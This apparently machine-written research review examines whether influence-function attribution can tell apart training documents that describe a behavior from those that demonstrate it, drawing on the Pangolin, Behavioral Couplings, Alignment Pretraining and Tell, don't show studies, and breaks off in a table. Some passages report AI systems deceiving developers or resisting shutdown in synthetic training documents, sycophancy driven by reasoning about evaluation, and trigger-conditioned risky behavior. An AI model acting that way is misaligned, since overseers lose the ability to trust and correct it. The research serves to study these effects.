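# Telling apart training documents that describe a behavior and documents that demonstrate it

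## Two kinds of training document and how their influence is scored

Training data attribution is the study of which training documents led a machine-learning model to a given output. A large language model learns by predicting the text of a vast collection of documents, and its developers often cannot trace a particular behavior to its source. Attribution methods score each document by its estimated contribution. The influence function, one of the most widely studied of these methods, originated in robust statistics in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled it up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

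A model can learn a behavior from text that demonstrates it or from text that only describes it. Researchers know how to compute influence scores for training documents, but it is much less clear how well those scores separate the two kinds.

### One behavior, three kinds of document

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fictional chatbot named Pangolin, which answers in German whatever language the user writes in, for an experiment on what models learn from documents about chatbots. A description states how a model, person or system behaves without carrying out the behavior. An English sentence stating that Pangolin answers in German is a description. A demonstration is an instance of the behavior in the form in which the model will later be tested, such as a chat transcript in which a user asks in English about the weather and Pangolin replies in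 German that it is raining. A narrated example falls between the two. For instance, a short story might have a hotel guest type a question to Pangolin and read the German reply. The behavior does occur in the story, but inside fiction, and a model could get good at continuing such stories without ever answering its own users in German.

Whether a document describes a behavior or demonstrates it depends on the test as well as the text. If the testers asked the model to write fiction about Pangolin, the story would be the demonstration. Real documents can also do both. For example, a product announcement can state the rule in its first paragraph and print a sample conversation in its second.

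A model can learn from the transcript mostly by imitation, but to learn from the description it also has to turn a fact about Pangolin into German sentences. In one version of the test by Berglund and colleagues, the prompt asks how the AI made by a fictitious company, Latent AI, would answer a question about the weather. The prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, so the model itself has to connect Latent AI to Pangolin, using one training document, and Pangolin to German, using another.

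This ability is called out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, applies the term when a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and none of that reasoning appears in the context window, the text the model is processing. In one of his examples, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, without writing down the year 1989, it has presumably combined two facts internally. Evans adds that other definitions are in use. In the broad sense relevant to attribution, the model uses information from training that is absent from the prompt and does not write out its reasoning.

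Berglund and colleagues define out-of-context reasoning in terms of influence. It occurs when a training document influences a model's response to a prompt that is not obviously connected to it. A footnote explains that the model would not have given the same answer if it had been trained on neither that document nor any other with the same information. Under this definition, claiming that a model reasoned out of context also means attributing its output to training data.

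Searching only for demonstrations can miss the source of a behavior. Berglund and colleagues found that models can learn such behaviors from descriptions alone, given enough paraphrases. An investigator who searched such a model's training data for transcripts of Pangolin speaking German would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the behavior had no source in the data. *Tell, don't show* (2023), which studies conflicts between statements and examples, notes that models that act on declarative facts would be more surprising and unpredictable to humans.

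The online post *Some quick follow up experiments to "Taken out of context"* illustrates why the distinction matters in practice, using the example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with their users. If models learned sycophancy from demonstrations that were rewarded in training, cleaning the data and supervising training better should reduce it. If they are instead sycophantic because they reason about how they might be evaluated, these measures may not help. That reasoning could draw on documents such as research papers about how developers test models, which contain no flattery to remove.

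### From two gradients to one score

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for each of millions of documents would take too much computation. The influence function avoids retraining by using calculus to estimate how the trained model would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

The calculation starts from a query, which is the output whose sources the investigator wants to find. For Pangolin, the query could be the prompt about the weather together with the German reply. Grosse and colleagues measure the query by f, the log-probability that the model assigns to the reply given the prompt. The gradient ∇f has one entry for each parameter, equal to the rate at which f changes as that parameter increases. Together, the entries give the direction in which to move the parameters to make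 the German reply more likely.

A document d also has a gradient, ∇L(d), where L is the loss that training lowers. For a text, L is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Moving the parameters along ∇L(d) makes d less likely, so a training step on d moves them the opposite way. If that step also raises f, d supports the query.

What remains is how far the parameters would move, and this depends on all the other documents. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N documents, and give document d a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

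H · dθ/dε + ∇L(d) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the curvature is high, a small move would spoil the model's predictions on many other documents, so the new minimum lies close by. Where it is low, the parameters can travel further. Multiplying by the inverse of H therefore shrinks the document's push along steep directions and stretches it along flat ones. The chain rule then carries the shift over to the query:

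score(d) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

Dividing the score by N gives the estimated change in f from adding one more copy of d to the training set. When f is the log-probability of the reply, a positive score means the document makes the reply more likely.

The sign convention for influence scores differs between papers. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use the loss on the query instead of its log-probability, and consider removing a document instead of adding it. The two reversals cancel, so supporting documents still get positive scores, although the formula has no minus sign. As they point out, the 2017 paper that brought influence functions into deep learning reports how the query's loss changes when a document is given more weight, so supporting documents get negative scores there.

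For a model with a billion parameters, the curvature matrix would have a billion rows and columns, making it far too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues first replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ along its diagonal so that it can always be inverted. They then approximate G with EK-FAC, which builds on an earlier method called K-FAC. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so the layer's block of G can be approximated using two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has a trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have about a million each. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions of this approximation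 and re-estimates how much the gradients vary along each of them.

The document gradients must also be computed, and doing this for every document in the corpus would take about as much compute as the original training. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. They either kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, as ranked by a variant of the standard search formula BM25, or scored a large unfiltered sample for many queries in a single pass. They warn that the word filter can miss the most interesting cases, in which a model generalizes between passages with few words in common. For example, the description of Pangolin shares no keywords with the prompt about Latent AI, so such a filter could discard it before anyone computed its influence.

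### A local change to a finished model

The derivation above assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of large neural networks, because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers usually stop training early. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) goes further and argues that the classical formula is undefined for deep networks because their Hessian has no inverse. The constant λ restores an inverse but changes what the formula estimates.

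Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the modified formula estimates by splitting the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Two are small numerical errors, from treating a curved response as a straight line and from inverting the matrix only approximately. Most of the gap came from the other three, which make the formula estimate something different from what retraining measures: the formula starts from the finished model while retraining starts from scratch, λ holds the parameters near their present values, and the model had not finished converging.

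The formula approximates a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it directly, one would adjust the finished model to fit document d slightly better (or worse, to imitate removal), while penalizing changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters. The score therefore estimates a small, local change to the existing model.

Bae and colleagues compared the two interpretations on five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, deleting one random training example at a time. The influence scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the local response, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the effect of retraining from scratch. The networks are small and each comparison uses only twenty deletions, but the difference is too large for these limitations to explain.

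The poor match with retraining may be partly due to noise in retraining itself. Two training runs on identical data give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that deleting one example from a large set shifts the range of possible models only slightly, so a single retrained model mostly reflects chance. They describe the leave-one-out test as "not broken, just noisy". They also prove, under assumptions weaker than the classical ones, that influence functions approximate this shift after long training. Their tests use small networks too.

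The local interpretation probably matters more for descriptions than for demonstrations. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. If a model learned early to connect the name Pangolin with German, and built later learning on that connection, a small adjustment to the finished model may reveal little of the connection's effect. A model also has almost no gradient on a document it predicts almost perfectly, so a memorized description could get a low raw score even though the model would never have spoken German without it.

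Another family of methods differentiates through the training run step by step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), this approach can account for a document's position in training, which the influence function cannot. It takes more compute, and most work on large language models uses the influence function.

### The same two documents under different scoring rules

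An example model with only two parameters shows how much depends on the details of the scoring. Each gradient here points in the direction that makes its text more likely, which absorbs the minus sign in the formula. The query, Pangolin's German reply, has the gradient (1, 1). The demonstration has the gradient (2, 0), which affects only the first parameter. The description has the gradient (1, 1), which is smaller than the demonstration's but points in exactly the same direction as the query's.

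Without any curvature correction, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. The demonstration gets 1×2 + 1×0 = 2, and the description also gets 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. Many researchers first divide each gradient by its length, so the score becomes a cosine and depends only on direction. The demonstration then gets 2/(√2 × 2), or 0.71, and the description gets 1. Suppose instead that the gradients keep their original lengths, but the loss curves four times as steeply along the second parameter as along the first. The curvature matrix is then diag(1, 4), and its inverse divides the second term by four. The demonstration still gets 2, but the description gets 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

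| Scoring rule | Demonstration (2, 0) | Description (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, no curvature | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine, no curvature | 0.71 | 1 |
| Dot product with curvature diag(1, 4) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Cosine with the same curvature | 0.89 | 1 |

The last row applies both corrections, and the description again scores higher. The documents and the model are the same in every row.

Published work uses versions of all these rules. Grosse and colleagues use curvature without normalizing. Sindlinger and colleagues normalize throughout and compare three treatments of curvature: none, K-FAC, and a method named TrackStar. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TrackStar, normalizes because passages with unusually large gradients otherwise appear among the top results for many queries. Sindlinger and colleagues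 found that 22 percent of their top results for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. They attribute this to normalization, which magnifies a single mention in a very short text. Descriptions are often one sentence long and transcripts often run to pages, so the choice to normalize could favor one kind over the other because of length alone.

Gradient size can also be mistaken for evidence of influence. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior with a known cause in a small language model during reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own sampled answers and a reward. Nautiyal then ranked the training steps by gradient size alone. This ranking found the responsible steps at more than four times the chance rate, and on two of three training runs it matched or beat the best method that targeted the behavior.

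Scoring rules also disagree outside toy examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve attribution methods on seven language models and five tasks. Even among gradient-based methods, the full rankings from versions with and without curvature had a negligible correlation. The scores from one version could still predict fairly well which of two documents the other would rank higher. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the prediction comes from a regression fitted separately to each query, and a consistently reversed order would also count as predictable. Agreement between gradient-based methods and methods based on shared words was low on every measure.

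The scores in the table also don't indicate whether a document describes the behavior or demonstrates it, because the calculation doesn't use that distinction. A high score means that the document's gradient, after any corrections the method applies, aligns with the query's gradient, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the behavior. A German weather forecast that never mentions a chatbot might score well on the Pangolin query because it makes German words about rain more likely. Sindlinger and colleagues say they ran controlled tests because a high score may come from some other feature that the document shares with the query.

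### Finding, weighting and sorting

Claims that attribution can separate descriptions from demonstrations run together three questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

One test is whether attribution finds descriptions at all. A method passes if it ranks the sentence about Pangolin near the top for the German reply when that sentence is in fact responsible. The wording of the test matters a great deal. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a word-search method, was better than the gradient method TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a given fact, while TrackStar was better at retrieving passages that change the model's prediction. But a factual prompt normally names the thing it asks about, which gives BM25 words to match. A gradient method would be most useful when the prompt and the description share no keywords, because word search then has nothing to match.

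An attribution method can find both descriptions and demonstrations and still weight them incorrectly against each other. In the table, curvature alone gives the demonstration 1.6 times the score of the description, and the formula provides no way to check whether that ratio is right. Retraining can test it, by removing the descriptions in one run and the demonstrations in another and measuring how much of the behavior survives each time. The results are not directly comparable with the scores, because the score is a local estimate and retraining measures the effect of removing a whole group of documents. The two groups can also replace or reinforce each other, so their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect.

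A person or another language model can tell by reading, without computing any gradients, that a sentence about Pangolin is a description and a transcript is a demonstration. In their summary of how models come to play roles, Grosse and colleagues trace the behavior mainly to "examples or descriptions" of similar behavior in the training data. They used influence scores to find the passages, but people had to read them to see which were examples and which were descriptions. Attribution is worth computing only if the documents it selects, once sorted, explain more accurately where the behavior came from than documents found by a keyword search or by reading the corpus.

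## Models that acquire a behavior from descriptions alone

Separating descriptions from demonstrations matters only if descriptions alone can produce a behavior. Early evidence that they can comes from the Pangolin experiments, though the effect was less consistent than the example's fame suggests.

### Seven chatbots and no transcripts

Berglund and colleagues worked with base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They fine-tuned these models, or trained them further, on a small dataset of descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, each with one task. The dataset contained no example of any chatbot doing its task. In the one-step test, the prompt names a chatbot and gives a user's question, and the model has to write the reply.

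In the first version of the experiment, the researchers wrote one sentence per chatbot and trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each. Accuracy across the seven tasks was at most 6 percent, against 2 percent before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT write 300 different versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. Training on these versions raised accuracy to 17 percent.

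It is unclear why paraphrases help. One clue is that a model trained on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to produce his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Models may learn a fact only in the word order they were trained on.

The need for paraphrases also makes attribution harder. Probably no single one of the 300 versions is necessary, so deleting one and retraining would change almost nothing. An investigator can reasonably add up the attribution scores of all 300, but must already know which documents belong together.

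In most of the experiments, the model did not train on descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues added three auxiliary chatbots, each with 50 demonstrations as well as descriptions. They hoped the model would learn from these three that descriptions predict behavior, and apply the lesson to the other seven. With both paraphrases and auxiliary demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model reached 37 percent on the standard prompt. Auxiliary demonstrations without paraphrases gave no improvement over the untrained model. One auxiliary chatbot answers in French, and its transcripts include reasoning that it must therefore reply in French. An attribution method might well rank those transcripts high for a German reply from Pangolin. That would not be a mistake, since they may have taught the model to act on what it had read about chatbots.

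The averages conceal large differences between tasks, here for the largest GPT-3 model with paraphrases and auxiliary demonstrations:

| Chatbot | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to everything | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Name the sentiment of the input | 10% |
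| Kakapo | Extract a name from the input | 10% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% |

Quokka's perfect score is the least informative because its description contains the entire required output, and a word search would find that description immediately. Pangolin is more useful for testing gradient methods because its description is in English and the reply is in German, but the behavior never appeared on this test.

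The two-step test, with only an alias in the prompt, was even harder, and the best model averaged 9 percent. With one wording of the prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test inputs, and Berglund and colleagues see no explanation for this other than out-of-context reasoning. The one-step scores in the table come from a different wording, so Pangolin's zero may be due as much to the prompt as to the training. Across seven prompts, the largest model's one-step average ranged from 5 to 42 percent.

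Accuracy rose with size across the four GPT-3 models, from 10 percent for the smallest to 14, 29 and 37 percent. Part of this trend reflects general ability, because larger models also do better on these tasks when the description is in the prompt. Recalling the descriptions was much easier than acting on them, and even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does. An attribution study should therefore use the behavior itself as its query, because a query that restates a description will give that description a high score whether or not the model ever acts on it.

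Berglund and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was already familiar with all of these tasks from pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. The model had already read plenty of German, and the descriptions taught it when to use it. A complete attribution of a German reply would therefore have to include the German text as well as the descriptions.

### Descriptions that take effect later

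The same researchers ran an experiment that amounts to a retraining test for descriptions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of two datasets, identical except that one lacked every description of Pangolin. Then they applied reinforcement learning, asking each model in English how Pangolin would review a film. A reply earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German.

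The model already trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88 percent of the time after 500 further training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. The model without those descriptions never learned to get the larger reward, and its average levelled off at 0.94. Each condition had 50 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

This shows that the descriptions were a cause of the outcome, but not the only one. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own German replies, which then worked as demonstrations. By the end, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, though far less often than when it named Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions were crucial for finding the reward and that the model ignored them afterwards. An influence function estimates effects around the finished model, so it would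 probably attribute the behavior mostly to the rewarded replies and very little to the descriptions. Retraining without the descriptions attributes nearly all of it to them. The two results would be compatible, but a developer who wanted to prevent the behavior would need to know about the descriptions.

More recent models show the same delayed effect without reinforcement learning. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 9 and 20 billion parameters, on documents about fictional characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. The 1,000 documents per character included encyclopedia-style articles and stories, so they mixed descriptions with narrated examples. After this training, the models rarely or never showed either trait. The researchers then fine-tuned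 them on ordinary questions and answers that demonstrated only one trait, such as the rubber-duck style. After that, the other trait appeared in 23 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the character and the model. It never appeared in models that received the same fine-tuning without the documents.

Fine-tuning on a different style or interest from the one in the documents brought out the hidden trait in at most 10 percent of responses. A system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for the first trait without mentioning the second also brought out the second, in 45 to 56 percent of responses. This is stronger evidence than the original Pangolin result that descriptions alone are enough, because these models had seen no question-and-answer example of either trait during the added training.

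Links between traits could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky 64 percent of the time, although no document mentioned the two together. They conclude that the origin of such a behavior is hard to trace, which is only partly right, because anyone who searched the documents for whisky would quickly find the relevant ones. It is harder to explain why harmless examples about rubber ducks led to the whisky recommendations, because an investigator has to connect documents that share neither trait. Deleting either the documents or the examples would remove the behavior completely, so retraining without each in turn would attribute the whole behavior to both.

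### Stories and claims about AI in pretraining

These experiments all add a small set of documents to a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens during pretraining, when the relevant text is a small fraction of the whole. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage with higher-quality data.

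One model was trained on the unfiltered data. Another was trained on data from which a word-based blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining corpus. Two more were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems either behave well or are misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

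Each test question put the model in the role of an AI facing a dilemma and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers had generated thousands of matching documents for each of 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, but none for another 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The last column gives the rate on the article questions after post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant), with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

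| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

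The documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect extended to questions for which no documents existed. It also persisted after post-training on more than two million conversations. When spread through training, documents about misaligned AI had a smaller effect, raising misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent, and they had almost no effect on the textbook questions.

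After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the model trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, the same documents make the base model more likely to choose misaligned actions but make the post-trained assistant less likely to, and a faithful attribution method would have to give them scores of opposite sign for the two models. When the documents came only at the end of pretraining, the rise in misalignment persisted after post-training. These documents had about a tenth as many tokens, so their timing mattered more than their number, and influence functions ignore timing. Each condition had a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

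Whether these results are about learning from descriptions depends on what the synthetic documents look like. The researchers gave a language model one of the test dilemmas, along with the action taken and the action rejected, and asked it for a research paper, news article, lecture, film summary or other text about an AI that makes this choice. They told the model to explain the decision through the AI's "preferences and propensities" and not to quote the options. One of the resulting documents, written as a research paper, describes an AI that checks code, finds a security flaw and reports it, although the report will bring scrutiny on the AI. The document attributes the decision to a general aversion to risk.

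Such a document is a narrated example with descriptive commentary, unlike Pangolin's descriptions, which state a rule without showing anyone following it. It also isn't a demonstration, because the model never sees an assistant answer one of the test questions. The models learned the multiple-choice format from unrelated questions in midtraining. But the documents closely resemble the test in content, since in each one an AI chooses between the same kind of alternatives. The study therefore shows that text about other AI systems can change how a model answers as an AI, but it doesn't isolate the effect of general statements.

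Tice and colleagues also tried long stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these worked much less well. They offer two possible explanations, which are that the stories are mostly plot and scenery and that they lack the high-stakes situations in the test. Either could account for the result, so it does not show that description is more effective than narration.

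Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, and examples did better than descriptions. They trained models to choose crews for trading ships under a fictional charter with seven rules. The training began with 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, followed by question-and-answer examples that covered five of the rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

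The researchers then removed the documents that showed models applying those two rules and replaced them with the same number of tokens of general description. Baines and colleagues report that the gain shrank in both models, by factors of 0.73 and 0.35. The removed documents did not use the chat format of the test, so they were closer to narrated examples than to demonstrations in the strict sense. Even so, the models learned less from statements about the rules than from examples of their use. Baines and colleagues conclude that a model learns such rules robustly only if examples appear somewhere in its training. Descriptions alone can produce a behavior, but at this scale they did so unreliably, and the same study found that a small share of conflicting examples could override them.

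All of this evidence comes from training models on different data and comparing them. That is the right way to show that a set of documents caused a behavior, but it is expensive and coarse. Each model in the pretraining study took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, and comparing two of them measures only the joint effect of billions of tokens. The comparison does not show which few documents mattered most, whether an influence function would have found them, or whether their narrative or their commentary caused the behavior. Berglund and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both leave attribution to future work. Their controlled datasets would suit it well, because an investigator would know in advance which documents caused the behavior.

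### Could both kinds of document push the same way?

How well gradient-based scores would work on these models depends on how training changes them internally. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning often acts like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Such a vector is called a steering vector because it steers the model toward a concept, such as caution.

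The study tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on four tasks. In the first, the model learns to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without labels, and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risky or safe. In the second, it sees distances from an unnamed city to known ones and has to name the city. In the third, it sees inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and has to identify the function. The fourth makes risky behavior depend on a trigger in the prompt.

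The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Confining these matrices to a single layer worked at least as well as using all layers on every task except the one with the trigger, where all methods failed the test. They recorded what the matrices added to the activations at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors lay almost exactly along one line. Replacing the matrices with a single fixed vector still produced the generalization, though less reliably. Training such a vector from scratch matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the three tasks without a trigger.

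Wang and colleagues infer that the model already has an internal representation of the concept, which many of its circuits use. Training finds a direction that activates this representation, and so changes behavior well outside the training task.

However, Wang and colleagues trained models on examples or observations and tested whether they could produce a description. They did not train on descriptions and test for behavior, as in the Pangolin tasks. Both kinds of training may plausibly lead to the same representation, so that "Pangolin answers in German" and a transcript of Pangolin doing so both activate something like "German-speaking assistant". That would have consequences for attribution, but Wang and colleagues did not compute influence scores, so the argument from here on is inference.

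Suppose that the added vector is the only thing training can change. A training step on the description moves it by a·u, and a step on the demonstration moves it by b·u, where u is the shared direction and a and b are positive numbers. With the same query gradient ∇f and curvature H as before, the scores are

score(description) = a · ∇fᵀH⁻¹u and score(demonstration) = b · ∇fᵀH⁻¹u.

The two scores differ only in the factors a and b, so their ratio is a/b for any query and any curvature. That ratio would depend on factors such as each document's length and how well the model already predicts it. If the method also divides each gradient by its norm, the two scores are equal. Attribution would find both documents but could not separate them.

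Ordinary fine-tuning changes weight matrices, so the description and the demonstration no longer tie, but the difference in their scores is unhelpful. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient at its output. The dot product of two such gradients is (δ·δ′)(x·x′). Even if the description and the demonstration push the layer's output in exactly the same direction, so that the first factor is equal, their inputs differ. A chat transcript's inputs are probably more similar to those of a chat query than a news sentence's inputs are. If x·x′ were, to invent numbers, 0.9 for the transcript and 0.3 for the sentence, the transcript would score three times as high because of its format, regardless of how much of the behavior the model had learned from it.

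Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function with different random seeds, and the vectors worked even though they pointed in markedly different directions. If two runs on identical data produce different directions, there is little reason to expect a run on descriptions and a run on demonstrations to produce the same one.

The characters in Hahm and colleagues' experiments raise another difficulty for this explanation. After the model had read about Ducky, its behavior on ordinary prompts hardly changed, but a constant push toward discouraging friendships should have been visible at once. Descriptions may mainly connect a name or a trait to a behavior, which the model then shows only when something triggers it. This does not rule the explanation out, because a vector need not be added everywhere. For the cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added it only at the code name,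 and the equivalent for Pangolin would be a vector added wherever its name appears. Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed vector could make the model respond to a trigger it had learned in training.

An experiment could settle this question without computing influence scores. It would train one vector on descriptions of Pangolin and another on its transcripts, then measure how much each improves the model's predictions on the other kind of document. If the vector trained on descriptions improves predictions on the transcripts nearly as much as the vector trained on transcripts does, gradients carry little information about which kind of document taught the behavior. Comparing the angle between the vectors would not be enough, because the vectors vary so much from seed to seed.

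## Descriptions set against demonstrations in one training set

Real training data mixes descriptions with demonstrations, and the two can conflict. *Tell, don't show*, by Alexander Meinke and Owain Evans, gives the example of a model writing a weather report for London in 2050. All the weather reports in its training data date from 2023 or earlier, so copying their statistics would produce 2023 temperatures. The training data also includes scientific papers stating that the climate will warm, and using those would produce higher temperatures. Meinke and Evans built small versions of this conflict to measure how far such statements shift a model's predictions when the demonstrations contradict them.

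### Medical advice from a model trained to refuse it

The first experiment used the assistant model Llama-2 7B Chat. The demonstrations were short chats about 16 body parts and 16 household objects. When the user asked how to deal with an infected ear, the assistant refused in a sentence beginning with "Sorry", but when the user asked about a broken chair, it gave advice beginning with "Sure".

In each run, the researchers picked four body parts and four objects at random and left out their chats, so the model trained on only 24 demonstrations. The other eight items appeared only in descriptions, such as a statement that chatbots should always answer questions about ankles. The descriptions prescribed advice for two of the body parts, which contradicted the pattern in the chats, and refusal for the other two, which matched it. The researchers split the objects the same way. They had GPT-4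 write 200 phrasings for each direction, since paraphrases had helped with the fictional chatbots. They told it to mention the topic early in the sentence, which may help if models learn facts only in the order the text presents them.

Meinke and Evans call these statements unrealized descriptions, because no demonstration in the training set confirms them. They also wrote 200 realized descriptions, which correctly describe how the assistant treats items that do appear in the chats. For example, one might say that chatbots refuse questions about ears, while a chat in the data shows such a refusal. Like the auxiliary chatbots in the Pangolin experiments, these were meant to show the model that descriptions predict behavior. Of the three resulting training sets, D contains only the demonstrations, D+US adds the unrealized descriptions, and D+US+RS also adds the realized ones.

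The models trained on D learned the pattern and extended it to the held-out items, choosing the right opening word 95 percent of the time. Their median probability of "Sure" was 89 percent for objects and 1 percent for body parts. To find out what the descriptions added, Meinke and Evans compared these models with the others, using a measure they call the direction-adjusted effect (DAE). For a question about item x and a model trained on set M,

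DAE = s · [ log( p_M(Sure | x) / p_M(Sorry | x) ) − log( p_D(Sure | x) / p_D(Sorry | x) ) ].

Each logarithm is the log-odds of advice over refusal, and their difference is the change that came with the descriptions. The factor s is +1 if the descriptions of x prescribe advice and −1 if they prescribe refusal, so a positive DAE always means the model moved in the prescribed direction. DAE is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

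Equal shifts in log-odds can be very different changes in probability. If descriptions prescribing advice about ankles raise the probability of "Sure" from 1 to 2 percent, the DAE is 0.70. If descriptions prescribing refusal about lamps lower it from 89 to 80 percent, the DAE is also 0.70.

Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats for D+US and 0.42 nats for D+US+RS, each with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.36. The paper's formula for this figure sums the items in a run, but its text describes an average. Realized descriptions did not strengthen the effect, though the intervals overlap too much to show that they weakened it.

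*Tell, don't show* illustrates the first result as a rise from 1 to 3 percent in the probability of answering "Sure", which is too large. A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.8, so 1 percent becomes about 1.8 percent. Reaching 3 percent would take a shift of 1.12 nats, which is above the confidence interval. The descriptions had a detectable effect, but a model that refused 99 of 100 medical questions would still refuse about 98.

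### Teachers from countries the model has only read about

The second task did not need a chat model, so Meinke and Evans could run it on four sizes of GPT-3 as well as two Llama-2 models. The 300 demonstrations were profiles of teachers. Each profile followed a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:" and gave the teacher's gender, name and age and a one-sentence description. In some runs about 80 percent of the European teachers were men and about 80 percent of the African teachers were women, and in others the researchers reversed the proportions.

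The descriptions covered six countries with no profiles, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. They stated that almost all teachers are women in one country of each pair and men in the other. A statement that Italy's teachers are mostly women contradicts what the model would otherwise predict from the profiles of French and Spanish teachers, but it does not contradict any single profile, because none comes from Italy.

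The table gives the average DAE in nats. Every row uses D+US except the second, which adds realized descriptions. The last four rows are controls.

| Version of the task | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Original, with realized descriptions | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.12 |
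| Prompt names the capital city | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
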